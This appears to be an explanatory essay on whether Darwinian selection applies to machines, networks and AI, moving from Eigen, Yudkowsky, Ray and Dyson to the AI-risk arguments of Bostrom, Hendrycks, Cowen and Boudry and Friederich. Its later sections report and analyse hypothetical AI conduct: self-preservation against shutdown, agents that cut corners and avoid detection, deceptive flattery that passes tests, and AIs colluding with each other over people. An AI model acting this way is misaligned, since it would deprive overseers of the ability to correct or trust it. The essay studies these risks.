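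The formula assumes that any error destroys the advantage and that no later error restores it. Real messages often keep their advantage despite some errors. Human DNA has about three billion symbols, far more than the formula allows, but people survive partly because most of those symbols can change without much effect.

Eigen's result posed a problem for theories of the origin of life. Copying long molecules accurately requires enzymes, but the instructions for making enzymes are themselves long molecules. Computers don't have this problem because engineers built in error correction from the start.

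They may have the opposite problem, since perfect copying produces no new variants, and selection stops once one design has replaced the rest. Boudry and Friederich cite most computer viruses as an example of reproduction without any source of mutation. They also ask whether variation among AI systems would come mainly from copying errors or from deliberate changes by designers. In ordinary software it clearly comes mainly from designers, since computers copy files too accurately for errors to contribute much.

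### Why companies and nanodevices might not evolve

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the habit of inferring evolution from competition in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). He was answering Perry Metzger, who had compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravity. Metzger thought that limited resources and competitors able to pass on their traits were enough to produce selection pressure. Yudkowsky used Price's equation to argue that this pressure can be close to zero.

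His first case is the company. Companies compete, go bankrupt and occasionally produce spin-offs, but a spin-off does not closely resemble its parent, because much of a company's character comes from a few senior people, who cannot be duplicated. If the resemblance fades after four generations, selection that happened more than four generations ago leaves no trace. DNA, by contrast, preserves information long enough for a gene with a 3% advantage to spread, which can take 768 generations, and for another gene that depends on it to then arise.

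Yudkowsky also compares how much information comes from selection and how much from design. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so a ten-round tournament that picks one entrant out of 1,024 supplies ten bits. A company's survival or bankruptcy supplies perhaps a handful of bits. A business plan that takes thousands of bits to describe must therefore have come mostly from the people who wrote it. This is a strong argument against treating today's companies as products of evolution, though it would be weaker if firms could copy themselves as accurately as Rainey imagines.

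Hypothetical nanodevices that would build copies of themselves atom by atom have the reverse problem. They could copy their instructions accurately for thousands of generations. But the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, had suggested encrypting the instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble all of them, leaving a mutant unable to do anything useful. Mistakes in building a device's body would not normally pass to its offspring either, because each new device would get an exact copy of the original instructions.

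Yudkowsky allows one exception. A robot arm that fails to place a certain atom might build another arm with the same atom missing, which would fail in the same way. This fault might let the device copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000. If one device weighed a trillionth of a gram and the population doubled every 1,000 seconds, the devices would match the mass of the Earth after about 132 doublings, in less than two days. In that time the faulty devices would gain less than one part in a million on the others. After that there would be no material left, and without frequent deaths to free some, there would be almost no new generations.

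Yudkowsky's conditions for complex adaptation are stricter than Lewontin's. Besides variation and inheritance, Yudkowsky requires traits that stay heritable over many generations and a steady turnover of the population. Tierra had that turnover because its reaper kept deleting programs.

A reader objected in the comments that a disaster might not need complex adaptation. If a nanodevice is supposed to stop copying itself when a switch turns it off, one mutation that breaks the switch could start unlimited growth. The objection is right, so the essay's reassurance applies only to disasters that would require complex adaptation, like the thousands of selected changes it takes to evolve an eye.

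### Does culture have the right units?

Machine designs are part of human culture, so objections to cultural evolution apply to them too. In "Does Culture Evolve?" (1999), the historian Joseph Fracchia and Lewontin himself argued that nobody had shown culture to consist of separate, countable units. Culture also has no clear rule of inheritance. A child gets genes from two parents, but picks up a language or a religion from family, school and everyone else. They also complained that Darwinian accounts leave out social power.

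Britain's railways illustrate the complaint about power. In the 1840s two track widths were competing, and in 1846 an Act of Parliament required most new passenger lines to use the narrower one. One has to know about the Act to understand why the narrow gauge spread after 1846, though one could also describe that gauge as the fitter variant because it left more copies.

The complaint about units is easier to answer. Godfrey-Smith points out that evolution needs heredity but does not strictly need replicators. In a species with two sexes, a child is not a copy of either parent, but it resembles them enough for selection to work. Inheritance could therefore depend on many causes and still be enough for selection, as long as offspring really do resemble their parents.

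Godfrey-Smith does accept that some units of culture are replicators. By his test, one thing is a copy of another if the two are similar and the first helped to produce the second in a way that explains the similarity. A photocopied page passes, but a custom that people piece together from many sources does not clearly pass. He suspects that true cultural replicators might be rare, or confined to unimportant cases "involving photocopiers". Such cases are important for machines, though, because software and many modern designs spread as computer files, which pass the test as clearly as photocopies do.

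### Variation with foresight

Another objection is that engineers do not vary designs blindly. They know some physics, can predict roughly what a change will do, and sometimes replace a whole design at once. Boudry and Friederich argue that a process becomes less typically Darwinian as intelligent planning directs more of it. They add that guidance matters even more in choosing among variants than in producing them.

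Campbell would reply that the engineers' knowledge came from earlier blind trials. Even if he is right, many of those trials took place in laboratories or in the engineers' heads. The growth of engineering knowledge would then be an evolutionary process, but that wouldn't show that selection among finished machines contributed much to their design.

How much selection contributes varies from case to case. It largely explains how Lipson and Pollack's robots move, since their program altered the designs at random. An aircraft company that calculates the shape of a wing, builds three prototypes and keeps the best uses selection only for the small final choice among the three.

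### More Darwinian and less Darwinian populations

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. The dimensions he considers include how accurately things reproduce, how much they vary, and whether success depends on an individual's own traits or on luck. He also considers whether small changes usually have small effects, which lets a population improve step by step. Populations range from marginal cases that barely qualify as Darwinian to what he calls paradigm cases, which can evolve complicated new structures.

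| Population | Accuracy of copying | Main source of new variants | What success mostly depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs in Tierra | High, with occasional errors | Random changes | The program's own code and its neighbours |
| RepRap printers | Exact for files, rougher for parts | Owners' ideas | Price and performance |
| Most computer viruses | Practically exact | Their human authors | The virus's code and its targets' defences |
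| Companies | Low | Managers' decisions | Staff, products and luck |

Tierra comes closest to the paradigm, partly because its programs can mutate and still work. The other populations in the table fall short in different ways. The framework identifies these shortcomings but doesn't produce an overall score, because nobody has a rule for weighing inaccurate copying against a lack of random variation.

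The graded view also explains how, given the same facts, Hendrycks can say that AI meets the conditions for natural selection and Boudry and Friederich can say that it is far from a paradigm case, without contradicting each other. Anyone predicting what kind of machine will evolve has to say which dimension the prediction relies on.

### A third replicator

The psychologist Susan Blackmore has argued since 2008 that universal Darwinism already applies to computer networks. In *Temes* (2010) she describes the Earth's history as a series of replicators, each building on the last. Genes gave rise to animals, including humans, who began to imitate one another. Imitation produced memes, which competed for space in human brains, and this competition favoured people with larger brains. Now, she says, machines are starting to copy, vary and select digital information, which she calls "temes" (later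 "tremes").

She admits that people still did most of the varying and selecting. In her answer for Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), she says a new replicator will have truly arrived once machines do the copying, varying and selecting. She cites two early signs, programs that recombine old texts into new essays and search engines that choose a new combination of pages for each request.

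Search engines are weaker evidence than they appear. A page of results normally disappears when the user closes it, so its particular combination of pages is not copied. The ranking affects which websites people read and imitate, but people still do part of the selecting. Skepticblog's *Memes and the Singularity* (2009) similarly objects that the cycle is incomplete without people, who supply the context and use of the information. It also raises the possibility that computer viruses already evolve independently of human brains. Most do not, because they copy themselves without varying.

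Blackmore expects temes to consume ever more energy while people matter less and less. Replying to a reader, she suggested that humans might end up supplying energy inside a larger system, as mitochondria do in cells, a comparison Rainey later made too. But growing electricity use is not in itself evidence of a third replicator, because people who simply wanted more computing would also build more computers and power stations.

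## Computer networks as an evolving superorganism

Blackmore looked for a new replicator among the files on computer networks. In the 1990s several writers had made a larger claim, that the network itself was becoming a living thing with people among its parts. They called it a superorganism, the word biologists use for ant colonies and beehives, whose members are so interdependent that the group can be described as a single living thing. People have compared society to an organism since at least Aristotle. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer worked out the comparison in detail but found nothing in society that corresponded to a brain, a role the internet later seemed to fill.

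### Metaman, the beehive and the global brain

In his 1993 book *Metaman*, the American biophysicist Gregory Stock gave that name to a superorganism made up of people and their crops, livestock, machines and buildings, held together by trade and telecommunications. He thought it already existed and expected people to merge ever more closely with their machines. The French biochemist Joël de Rosnay thought a similar planetary organism, which he called the "cybiont", was only beginning to form. In *L'homme symbiotique* (1995), he described it as made up of people, cities and computers, with individuals living somewhat like cells in a body.

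Kevin Kelly, then executive editor of *Wired*, was more interested in how such a superorganism could develop. In *Out of Control* (1994) he drew on beehives, where no bee is in charge, and on evolving programs such as Tierra. He predicted that engineers would have to breed their most complicated machines because nobody could design them part by part. These machines would adapt and recover from damage, but people could not fully predict or control them. Kelly's prediction depends on selection, unlike Stock's and de Rosnay's. But breeding needs many copies to choose from, and there is only one global network, so breeding could produce programs for the network without producing the network itself.

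In *The Global Superorganism* (2007), the Belgian systems theorist Francis Heylighen complains that most accounts of this kind point out analogies without analysing how the organism works. He bases his own account on autopoiesis, or self-production. A system is autopoietic if its parts keep producing one another in a closed loop, as the molecules of a cell do. In society, people and machines together produce more people and more machines. Heylighen applies the term only to global society, because every country imports some of what it needs. On this definition, something can be alive without reproducing, and Heylighen gives the example of a childless aunt.

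Heylighen calls the superorganism's nervous system the global brain. In 1996 he and Johan Bollen described how the web might learn, for instance by strengthening the links that people use most. Marshall's imaginary machine of 1867 learned similarly, by tightening the band between wheels that turned together. But according to the reading list *References on the Global Brain / Superorganism*, Heylighen and Donald Campbell, the psychologist of blind variation, had concluded in 1995 that humanity could not yet count as a superorganism. Worker ants mostly leave reproduction to their queen, whereas people have their own families and compete with one another.

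### Ray's reserve for wild programs

Thomas Ray tried to make evolution happen on the network. The programs in Tierra had stopped developing in the memory of a single computer, so he planned to give them more space in *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (Ray, 1995). Volunteers would run Tierra in the background on their own computers, and the programs would travel between these machines over the internet. Tierra would use only idle computing time, so more would be available at night. Ray expected selection to favour programs that moved around the planet to stay on its dark side. He thought programs would do even better if they could sense where computing time was plentiful without all crowding onto the same machine.

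Ray hoped that the programs would then create opportunities for one another. Some tropical rainforests grow on clean white sand, yet they contain hundreds of thousands of species. Most of these species are adapted to other species, not to the sand. The California Academy of Sciences reported in 1994 that Ray was also working on a real reserve in the Costa Rican rainforest.

Under Ray's proposal, people would eventually harvest programs from the digital reserve. He argued that someone who knew only algae could not have imagined maize, let alone bred algae into it, so he wanted natural selection to produce wild programs first. Explorers would then look for useful ones, breed them on digital farms and neuter them before sale so that they could not spread. This domestication would leave people in control of the finished product but not of the reserve.

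In *Provoking a Spontaneous Complexity Increase* (1996), Ray still hoped that thousands of people would take part. The Network Tierra experiments that followed started with a hand-written program made of ten "cells", processes that run at the same time. Two cells each copied half of the program, while the other eight compared conditions on different computers to find a suitable one for the offspring. Ray measured progress by the number of cell types, with each type running a different part of the code.

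In some runs the organisms degenerated into a single cell type. In others, Ray reported in *Evolution of Complexity*, the sensing cells split into two kinds with different tasks, which raised the number of cell types from two to three. Ray took this as a first sign of the increase he was looking for, but he admitted that digital evolution had "a very limited record of accomplishments". His programs reproduced, varied and competed across a network, but they became only slightly more complex.

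### George Dyson's two origins of life

The historian George Dyson gave the argument its fullest form in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997), which took its title from Butler. Dyson, the son of the physicist Freeman Dyson, grew up at the Institute for Advanced Study, where von Neumann built his computer. Most of the book is history, from Thomas Hobbes, who described the state as an artificial person in *Leviathan* (1651), to the methods that carry data across the internet. Dyson claimed that all intelligence is collective, since a mind is made of neurons that can't think. He believed that people and computers were forming a new intelligence that no one had planned.

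Dyson took from Barricelli the idea that complex things arise when simpler ones join. A sentence is easier to find by combining words than by combining letters. For a sentence of five five-letter words, there are about 2 × 10³⁵ strings of letters, but only 10²⁰ combinations of words from a dictionary of 10,000 such words. Dyson saw software growing in this way, as basic instructions became subroutines, then programming languages and operating systems. He expected the internet to join programs into something larger. But a dictionary saves so much searching only because somebody has already found the words, and programmers usually chose what to combine for a purpose.

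Dyson's other main source was his father's book *Origins of Life* (1985). Freeman Dyson distinguished the replication of DNA molecules, which makes exact copies, from the reproduction of cells, which makes similar ones. He suggested that life had begun twice. Primitive cells appeared first. They had a metabolism, a self-sustaining set of chemical reactions, and split into roughly similar cells. Replicating molecules appeared later, perhaps as parasites inside those cells, and eventually became their genes.

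The idea of two origins is attractive because the unlikely events don't have to coincide. Suppose each had one chance in 100 of happening in any million years. If both had to happen within the same million years, the average wait would be about 10 billion years, more than twice the age of the Earth. If the first kind of life could arise and survive until the second appeared, the average total wait would be about 200 million years.

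George Dyson applied this theory to machines, arguing that an electronic metabolism came first. In the summer of 1951 the Institute's computer ran a hydrogen bomb calculation for about 60 days, and checks found only about half a dozen errors. Replicating code arrived in 1953 with Barricelli's numbers and then multiplied. IBM supplied 6,000 lines of code with a computer in 1954, and its OS/360 operating system contained nearly 400,000 instructions in 1966. Floppy disks later carried code between personal computers, and the internet let it spread almost instantly.

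An obvious objection is that people write and copy software. Dyson answers that software corresponds to DNA, not to a whole organism. DNA also relies on a cell's machinery to copy it, so software's dependence on computers and people strengthens the analogy. He is right about copying, and Hull's distinction between replicators and interactors leads to the same conclusion. But his answer doesn't address the fact that people also write software, so most of its variation, unlike that of DNA, comes from designers.

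The metabolic half of the analogy is weaker. In Freeman Dyson's theory, the first cells multiplied on their own, so a rough kind of selection could improve them long before they had genes. The computer of 1951 did not reproduce, and engineers designed its successors. If the engineers and their factories are counted as part of the metabolism, then it was running long before 1951, and the theory no longer describes the origin of anything new.

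Treating code as a replicator helps explain why some operating systems succeeded. Programmers prefer to write for the system with the most users, and users prefer the system with the most programs. Microsoft's MS-DOS could therefore spread because it was already widespread, even if people would have found another system better to use. However, Microsoft also profited from every copy, as cigarette makers profit from every cigarette sold.

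### Intelligence without a plan

Dyson followed Barricelli in treating intelligence as efficient search. Barricelli had pointed out that nobody calls a person stupid because a single neuron needs no intelligence to do its job. He thought that evolution as a whole might likewise be intelligent, even though an unfit animal needs no intelligence to die. Dyson applied this argument to computers and warned against concluding that machines are collectively stupid because each one is.

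This removes an objection, but it isn't evidence that the network is intelligent, since a traffic jam also has many interacting parts. Brains work because animals with badly wired brains left fewer descendants over hundreds of millions of years, and because each brain learns. Dyson needed some comparable process to organise the network.

Salon's review *Will the Net spawn intelligent life?* found it unclear how cables and data would add up to a new intelligent species, but said this did little harm to Dyson's book, which it considered as much history as speculation. Richard Mateosian, in *IEEE Micro*, observed that Dyson "makes no predictions" and wasn't sure that the book had an identifiable thesis. He picked out Dyson's remark that "nature, I suspect, is on the side of the machines".

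The philosopher Peter Suber, in *Review of George Dyson, Darwin Among The Machines*, found a thesis in the book and called it an argument disguised as a history. He thought Dyson's reflections at the ends of the chapters were "important if true", but too brief and not closely tied to the evidence, though he allowed that it might be too early for a detailed defence. He liked that Dyson, instead of imagining the familiar robot that thinks on its own, expected machine intelligence to include people and evolve together with them.

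Dyson told Salon that the arrival of many-celled organisms was "the end of freedom" for single-celled ones, and that "we're at that stage now". He also worried that individuals might become less intelligent as the collective became more intelligent, just as a child's brain sheds neurons it doesn't use.

### A population of one

On Suber's reading, Dyson regards the partnership of people and machines as subject to natural selection. But selection requires a population, and there is only one global network. It has no rivals or offspring, so natural selection can't have shaped it as a whole.

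Biologists had already made this objection to the Gaia hypothesis, which the chemist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis developed in the 1970s. It proposes that living things together keep the Earth's air and climate suitable for life. In 1981 the biochemist Ford Doolittle objected that natural selection had no way to produce such cooperation. Dawkins argued in *The Extended Phenotype* that selection could produce it only if a set of planets competed and the well-regulated ones spread their life to new worlds.

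The internet once had rivals, such as France's Minitel and the private networks of computer manufacturers. Competition with them may have influenced the internet's basic rules for exchanging data. But these networks were smaller, and any feature that exists only on a planetary scale appeared after the internet had won. Heylighen suggests that societies occasionally reproduce, as Britain did when it founded colonies that inherited its language and technology. Global society has not, and it would have to settle other planets to reproduce in this way.

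### Selection among the parts

Another reply is that selection among the parts can improve the whole. Lovelock and Andrew Watson showed how in 1983 with Daisyworld, a model of a planet where only dark and white daisies grow. While the planet is cold, dark daisies do better because they absorb sunlight and warm themselves, and as they spread they warm the planet too. When its sun grows brighter, white daisies do better because they reflect the light, and their spread cools the planet. The temperature stays fairly steady over a wide range of sunlight, even though the planet doesn't compete with other planets.

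Heylighen makes a similar argument about the economy. A company that needs news quickly will drop the firms that print and deliver reports once it can get the same news by email. Every supplier faces this kind of pressure, so each adapts to its neighbours, and the network becomes more efficient "without need for external selection".

Daisyworld works because whatever helps a daisy also happens to bring the planet closer to a comfortable temperature. If dark daisies did better on a hot planet, their spread would make it hotter still. The comparison with a real network therefore depends on whether the network's parts benefit from what is good for the whole.

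In *Glimpsing the Global Brain* (Heylighen and Wilson, 2021), the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson argued that a system becomes adapted as a whole only if something selects its parts for their effect on the whole. He noted that an ecosystem can be stable without working well, and that in some primate groups the bullies win. Heylighen agreed that improving each part separately doesn't optimise the whole, but he thought that nobody could know enough to optimise a whole society and that local adjustment usually works. In a market, for example, a shortage raises the price, and suppliers produce more without having to understand the economy.

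An early failure of the internet supports Wilson. In October 1986 the speed of a connection between two sites in Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, dropped from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Computers re-sent data whenever it seemed lost, which made sense for each of them but worsened the congestion. The engineer Van Jacobson and his colleagues wrote software that sends data more slowly when some goes missing. A computer that ignored this rule could take more than its share of the network's capacity, so selection among computers would not have favoured the rule. It spread because the people who maintained operating systems included it, deliberately adapting the network as a whole.

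### Survival without offspring

Doolittle later defended a version of Gaia. In "Natural Selection through Survival Alone, and the Possibility of Gaia" (2014), he argued that things that never reproduce can still undergo selection if some last longer than others.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 separate networks, none ever founds another. Half are fragile, with a 50% chance of failing in any decade, and half are sturdy, with a 10% chance. After fifty years about 16 fragile networks and 295 sturdy ones remain, so the sturdy share has risen from 50% to 95%. Doolittle argues that this improvement can continue because the survivors keep changing, and those that last longest have the most time to acquire further features that help them last. Without such changes, the improvement would seem bound to stop, as in the navy that builds no new ships.

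This weakens the requirement for offspring but still requires more than one network. A single network either survives or fails, and its survival may be luck. One can say at most that it keeps changing until it reaches an arrangement that lasts, as a river may shift its bed until its course is stable. Heylighen told Wilson that evolution of this kind needs no deaths. When Belgium elects a new government, he said, nobody thinks Belgium has died. Wilson replied that the old arrangement had died, and that in business most innovation comes from new companies replacing old ones.

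Whether or not this counts as selection, it can't explain much of the network's design. By Yudkowsky's accounting, if the whole network went through a hundred crises and had an even chance of surviving each one, the outcomes would supply about a hundred bits of information. The software that runs the network contains many millions of bits. Nearly all of that information must have come from engineers and from competition among programs, companies and other smaller things.

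The network has become more integrated as its parts have specialised and come to depend on one another, which is most of what Stock, de Rosnay and Heylighen described. But a network can become integrated without selection acting on it as a whole, and integration can make it more fragile. In July 2024 a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million computers and grounded flights in several countries. An organism shaped by a long history of selection would probably have some defence against so simple a fault.

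In remarks about operating systems reprinted in Edge's *A Universe of Self-Replicating Code*, Dyson called the analogy with biological organisms "highly tenuous" and "just the beginnings of something".

### From the global brain to AI

Dyson still expects intelligence that nobody designed in detail. In "The Third Law", his chapter in the collection *Possible Minds* (2019), he argued that any system simple enough to understand is too simple to behave intelligently, and that nobody could therefore ever prove an AI to be good. Companies built today's neural networks on purpose, but the networks fit his view fairly well because their makers can't fully explain them.

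Kelly doubts that AI will surpass people in every respect. In "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" (2017) he argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so minds can't simply be ranked one above another. He compared this with evolution, which has produced many differently adapted species rather than a ladder with humans at the top. He expected many kinds of specialised artificial minds. But a system could displace people if it were better only at the things that matter in a particular contest.

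Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, agrees with Boudry and Friederich that people select AI for its usefulness, and that this selection gives it no drive to dominate. He adds that a language model doesn't produce its own parts and would do nothing to restore the electricity if it failed. He worries more that AI will flatter its users and confirm their delusions. In the long run he still expects a global brain in which people and AI work together.

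Müller and his colleagues argue that imperfect tests also favour whatever evades them, which would make selection for usefulness less reassuring. Heylighen's own theory raises another difficulty, because in 2007 he classed global society, including its machines, as a living system that maintains itself. He also notes that the staff and equipment of data centres keep the electricity flowing. So even if a language model has no interest in its own survival, by his definition it belongs to a larger system that acts to keep it running.

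## The argument returns as a warning about AI

Moravec thought we should be glad to see our machines carry on without us. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) was less hopeful. In *The future of human evolution*, he explored ways in which evolution could go on producing complex and intelligent things while gradually eliminating every kind of being we care about. This would contradict the common view that evolution leads to higher and more valuable forms of life.

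Suppose one kind of mind uses 5% of its resources for music and friendship, while another uses everything to make copies of itself. The first kind therefore leaves 5% fewer copies in each generation. If the music lovers start as 99% of the population, they fall to half in about 90 generations and to less than 0.5% in 200. This happens without anyone attacking them, and the minds that replace them may be very clever.

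Bostrom argued that under certain conditions the only possible remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change the "fitness function" of future intelligent beings, the rule that links their traits to the number of copies they leave. One example would be a tax on copying that exempted the music lovers. The policy would have to be global because a country that didn't collect the tax would soon hold most of the population.

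### Self-preservation without selection

A machine could also come to protect itself without evolving. In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued, in a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, that AIs will have "a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless people explicitly build them otherwise. He reasoned that a machine has to keep running to achieve almost any goal. A robot can't deliver the post after someone switches it off, so a robot that plans well has a reason to stop them, even if delivering the post is its only goal. Money, computing power and influence also help with many different goals. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence, because machines with different goals would seek the same means.

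Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on a population, copying or inheritance, and would apply to the first machine clever enough to see that a switch can stop it. Selection requires generations, but it can act on machines that don't plan. For example, an app that is hard to delete will tend to outlast one that is easy to delete, even though neither has a concept of survival.

The two arguments can also predict different behaviour. Dan Hendrycks, whose 2023 paper did most to revive the evolutionary argument, points out that selection favours whatever spreads an agent's information, so an agent may share power with similar agents or even sacrifice itself for them. He also doubts a favourite example of earlier writers, an AI that tries to turn the world into paperclips, because such a system would compete badly against more sensible ones.

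Heylighen rejects instrumental convergence. He argues that real decisions involve so many interacting variables that no computer could calculate how well every possible outcome serves a goal. He is probably right that this calculation is impossible, but a machine doesn't need to evaluate every outcome to predict that it can't finish a job if someone turns it off.

### Hendrycks's premises

Hendrycks starts from Lewontin's conditions and expects AI to meet all of them. He argues that AI systems will vary because there will be many of them and their users will want different things. An army and a bank, for example, will each adapt AI to their own work. Several different systems together also tend to give more accurate answers than one alone, so even a single user has a reason to keep a variety.

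Hendrycks uses the word "retention" for inheritance, and requires only that each version resemble the one before. Developers can copy a system and alter it, train a new one to imitate it, or start over with the same data and methods.

Fitness differs because people adopt some systems more than others. Hendrycks illustrates this with web browsers. Google's Chrome spread as it gained features that people liked, while Microsoft's Internet Explorer became known as slow and unsafe. Microsoft issued the last version of Explorer in 2022, and its replacement, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome. But selection benefited customers in this example, so Hendrycks needs a further premise to reach an alarming conclusion.

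The premise is that selection favours selfish traits. Suppose two companies each use an AI agent to run their marketing. One tells its agent never to break the law, and the other tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has and more, so Hendrycks expects it to do better on the whole and rivals to copy it. Similarly, an AI deeply entangled in a company's daily work will outlast one that the company can easily turn off. Managers will check their agents less as the months pass without trouble, since checking costs money.

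Competition between countries could have the same effect. Hendrycks imagines a government at war that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its weapons if it gives AI more power over them, but expects certain defeat if its enemy does this and it doesn't. Both governments might then take the risk. He concludes that the most influential AIs will probably act against human interests, and that people could lose control of their future.

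Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly, to describe behaviour that spreads a system's information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it, so an AI that takes over a clerk's job counts as selfish. By that definition, the power loom was selfish too. The broad definition makes the premise easier to accept, but the conclusion then covers ordinary unemployment as well as catastrophe. Evidence that AI will cause unemployment is not evidence that it will cause catastrophe.

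Hendrycks also says that once the conditions hold, the only remaining question is how intense selection will be. It could be negligible, as Yudkowsky had argued about companies, but Hendrycks expects it to be strong if AI systems change quickly, differ widely and face fierce competition.

### Why evolved machines might not help us

Animals often help one another, so Hendrycks has to explain why evolved AI wouldn't help people. One cause of helpfulness is kinship. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping a relative tends to spread if

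r × b > c,

where r measures how closely the two are related, b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper, both counted in offspring. For full siblings r is one half, so the help must bring the sibling more than twice what it costs the helper. Between a person and an AI, r is practically zero, and no benefit is large enough. Between two copies of the same AI it is close to one, so kinship would favour AIs that help each other.

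Animals also help those who can return the favour. People could return an AI's favours for a time, but Hendrycks thinks a far more capable AI would gain little from cooperating with us, just as we gain little from cooperating with ravens. Marshall had hoped that natural selection would give his machines sympathy and a moral character. Hendrycks accepts that AIs may come to cooperate, but he expects them to do so with each other, not with people.

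This part of the argument does not account for selective breeding. Hamilton's rule describes what happens when nobody outside the family rewards helpful behaviour. Breeders have made many dogs helpful, even though dogs, like AIs, are not close relatives of ours.

### Remedies

Hendrycks proposes several defences and admits that every one of them has weaknesses. Developers could give an AI an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks harmful actions, or inspect its neural network for signs of deception. They could also have it consult a simulated "moral parliament", in which each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be right. The AI would follow whatever compromise the delegates reached.

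He also suggests that AIs could band together to restrain any member that sought too much power, as human groups have done with bullies. This would fail if one AI became stronger than all the rest combined, or if the whole group turned on people. Finally, he wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aviation, to withhold rights from AIs for several decades, and to cooperate to remove the competitive pressure.

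This last proposal matters most by Hendrycks's reasoning. If a conscience makes an AI less profitable, firms that install one will lose business to firms that don't, unless the law requires all firms to do so. Bostrom had reached much the same conclusion when he called for a global policy.

### Cowen asks for a model

In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, that Hendrycks had offered verbal arguments instead of a formal model. Cowen wrote that biology and economics have many suitable models. Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%.

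Cowen wanted any such model to reflect that people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, and that few employers look for a ruthless assistant. He also wanted it to include people's ability to use contracts. Economists have long studied how employers can reward workers so that their interests match, and Cowen thought people could do this with AIs, at least for a while. If the AIs did no work at all, people would stop investing in them.

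Both points are sensible, but an AI can please people without serving their interests. Hendrycks had already noted that trainers who reward an AI for answers they believe to be true also reward it for repeating their mistakes. And a contract works only if the AI wants something that people can withhold, and if people can tell how well it has done the job.

Even a crude model shows what the answer depends on. Suppose agents that cut corners get 10% more copies than honest ones, because they earn more, but owners scrap the ones they catch. If owners catch a share q of them in each generation, the corner-cutters leave

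1.1 × (1 − q)

copies for every copy of an honest agent. They spread if this is more than 1, which means if owners catch fewer than about 9% of them.

| Extra copies from cutting corners | Share that owners must catch to stop the spread |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 33.3% |
| 100% | 50.0% |

Hendrycks and Cowen could both accept this arithmetic, though neither gave figures. Hendrycks expects cutting corners to bring large gains and to be hard to detect, while Cowen doubts that people would want such agents.

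### Tame machines

Boudry and Friederich reply that AI is domesticated, because people decide which systems get copied. GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. They add that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe. If an army selected AIs for killing, the machines would be deadly but still fully domesticated, much like the vicious dogs some breeders have produced on purpose.

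They also deny that commercial competition must make a technology more dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of security failures revealed after a bomb destroyed one of its flights over Lockerbie in 1988. Nuclear power also became safer, although some early critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

The comparison with airlines is fair but limited, because passengers are on the plane and so have an unusually strong reason to care about safety. If an AI agent cheats a company's suppliers or pollutes a river, its owner may gain while others are harmed. Regulation can correct this, as it did for aviation. Boudry and Friederich grant that AI is harder to regulate than a nuclear reactor, because it has so many uses and its makers don't fully understand how it works.

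They answer that people can select for the traits they want without understanding the mechanism. Farmers bred crops successfully for thousands of years before anyone knew about DNA. Breeding sometimes went wrong, and some potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. But an AI, unlike a potato, might behave better when people are watching it.

Boudry and Friederich think that the argument from deception risks being circular. An AI that hides its selfish motives must already have them, so deception can't explain where they came from. For natural selection to explain them, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it.

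Hendrycks's example of flattery suggests that the argument need not be circular. If users prefer an AI that agrees with them, developers will copy the traits that produce agreement, including a tendency to mislead, before the AI has any motive to hide. Hendrycks also cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's observation that people with predatory tendencies usually restrain themselves when they expect punishment, which is why societies have punished such behaviour for thousands of generations without eliminating it. Still, Hendrycks provides no evidence of a gradual build-up in AI, and Boudry and Friederich are right to ask for it.

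They concede that AI would be dangerous if it went "feral" and competed for computing time and money. Even then, they suspect that blind selection might not last, because superintelligent machines would surely rather plan their own successors than rely on trial and error. But if many AIs each planned their own successors, no one would control the competition between them. Companies plan too, and many still go bankrupt. The AI designs that led to the most copies would still become the most common.

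### The exchange in PNAS

In 2026 the dispute moved to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), where Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published their paper on evolvable AI. They want people to keep AI reproduction under central control. Boudry responded with a letter in July, and the three replied that tests miss rare failures and that bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics.

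A calculation supports their point about rare failures. Suppose an AI does something disastrous once in every 10,000 tasks. An evaluator who gives it 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no such failure. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, it will fail about a hundred times daily. Testing it on more tasks helps, but the evaluator would need about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure.

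The comparison with antibiotics is less exact, because a company can withdraw a model but a doctor can't recall a strain of bacteria. Identical copies also share their faults, so finding a fault in one is enough to justify withdrawing them all. Suppose 1,000 copies of an AI are in use and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing a fault in a given month. The chance that at least one does so is about 63%. This gives AI breeders an advantage that dog breeders never had. They lose some of it if users modify their copies to behave differently, and all of it if the company would rather keep selling the model.

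Central control of reproduction would make such recalls easier and help prevent the ecosystem scenario, in which the environment does the selecting. But it would not correct a test that rewarded the wrong behaviour, and a mistake by the central authority would affect every system it approved.

### Machines that design their successors

The breeder's position changes if AI systems design new ones. Harris (2026) notes in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* that they already play a substantial and growing part in this work. Mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, whereas an AI might design a successor that has little in common with itself. Harris therefore arranges all possible programs on an endlessly branching tree, where each program has a certain probability of designing each of its possible successors and no line returns to an earlier program.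 In the model, people can't control the designs, but they decide how much computing power goes to each program's successors, and this amount is defined as the program's fitness.

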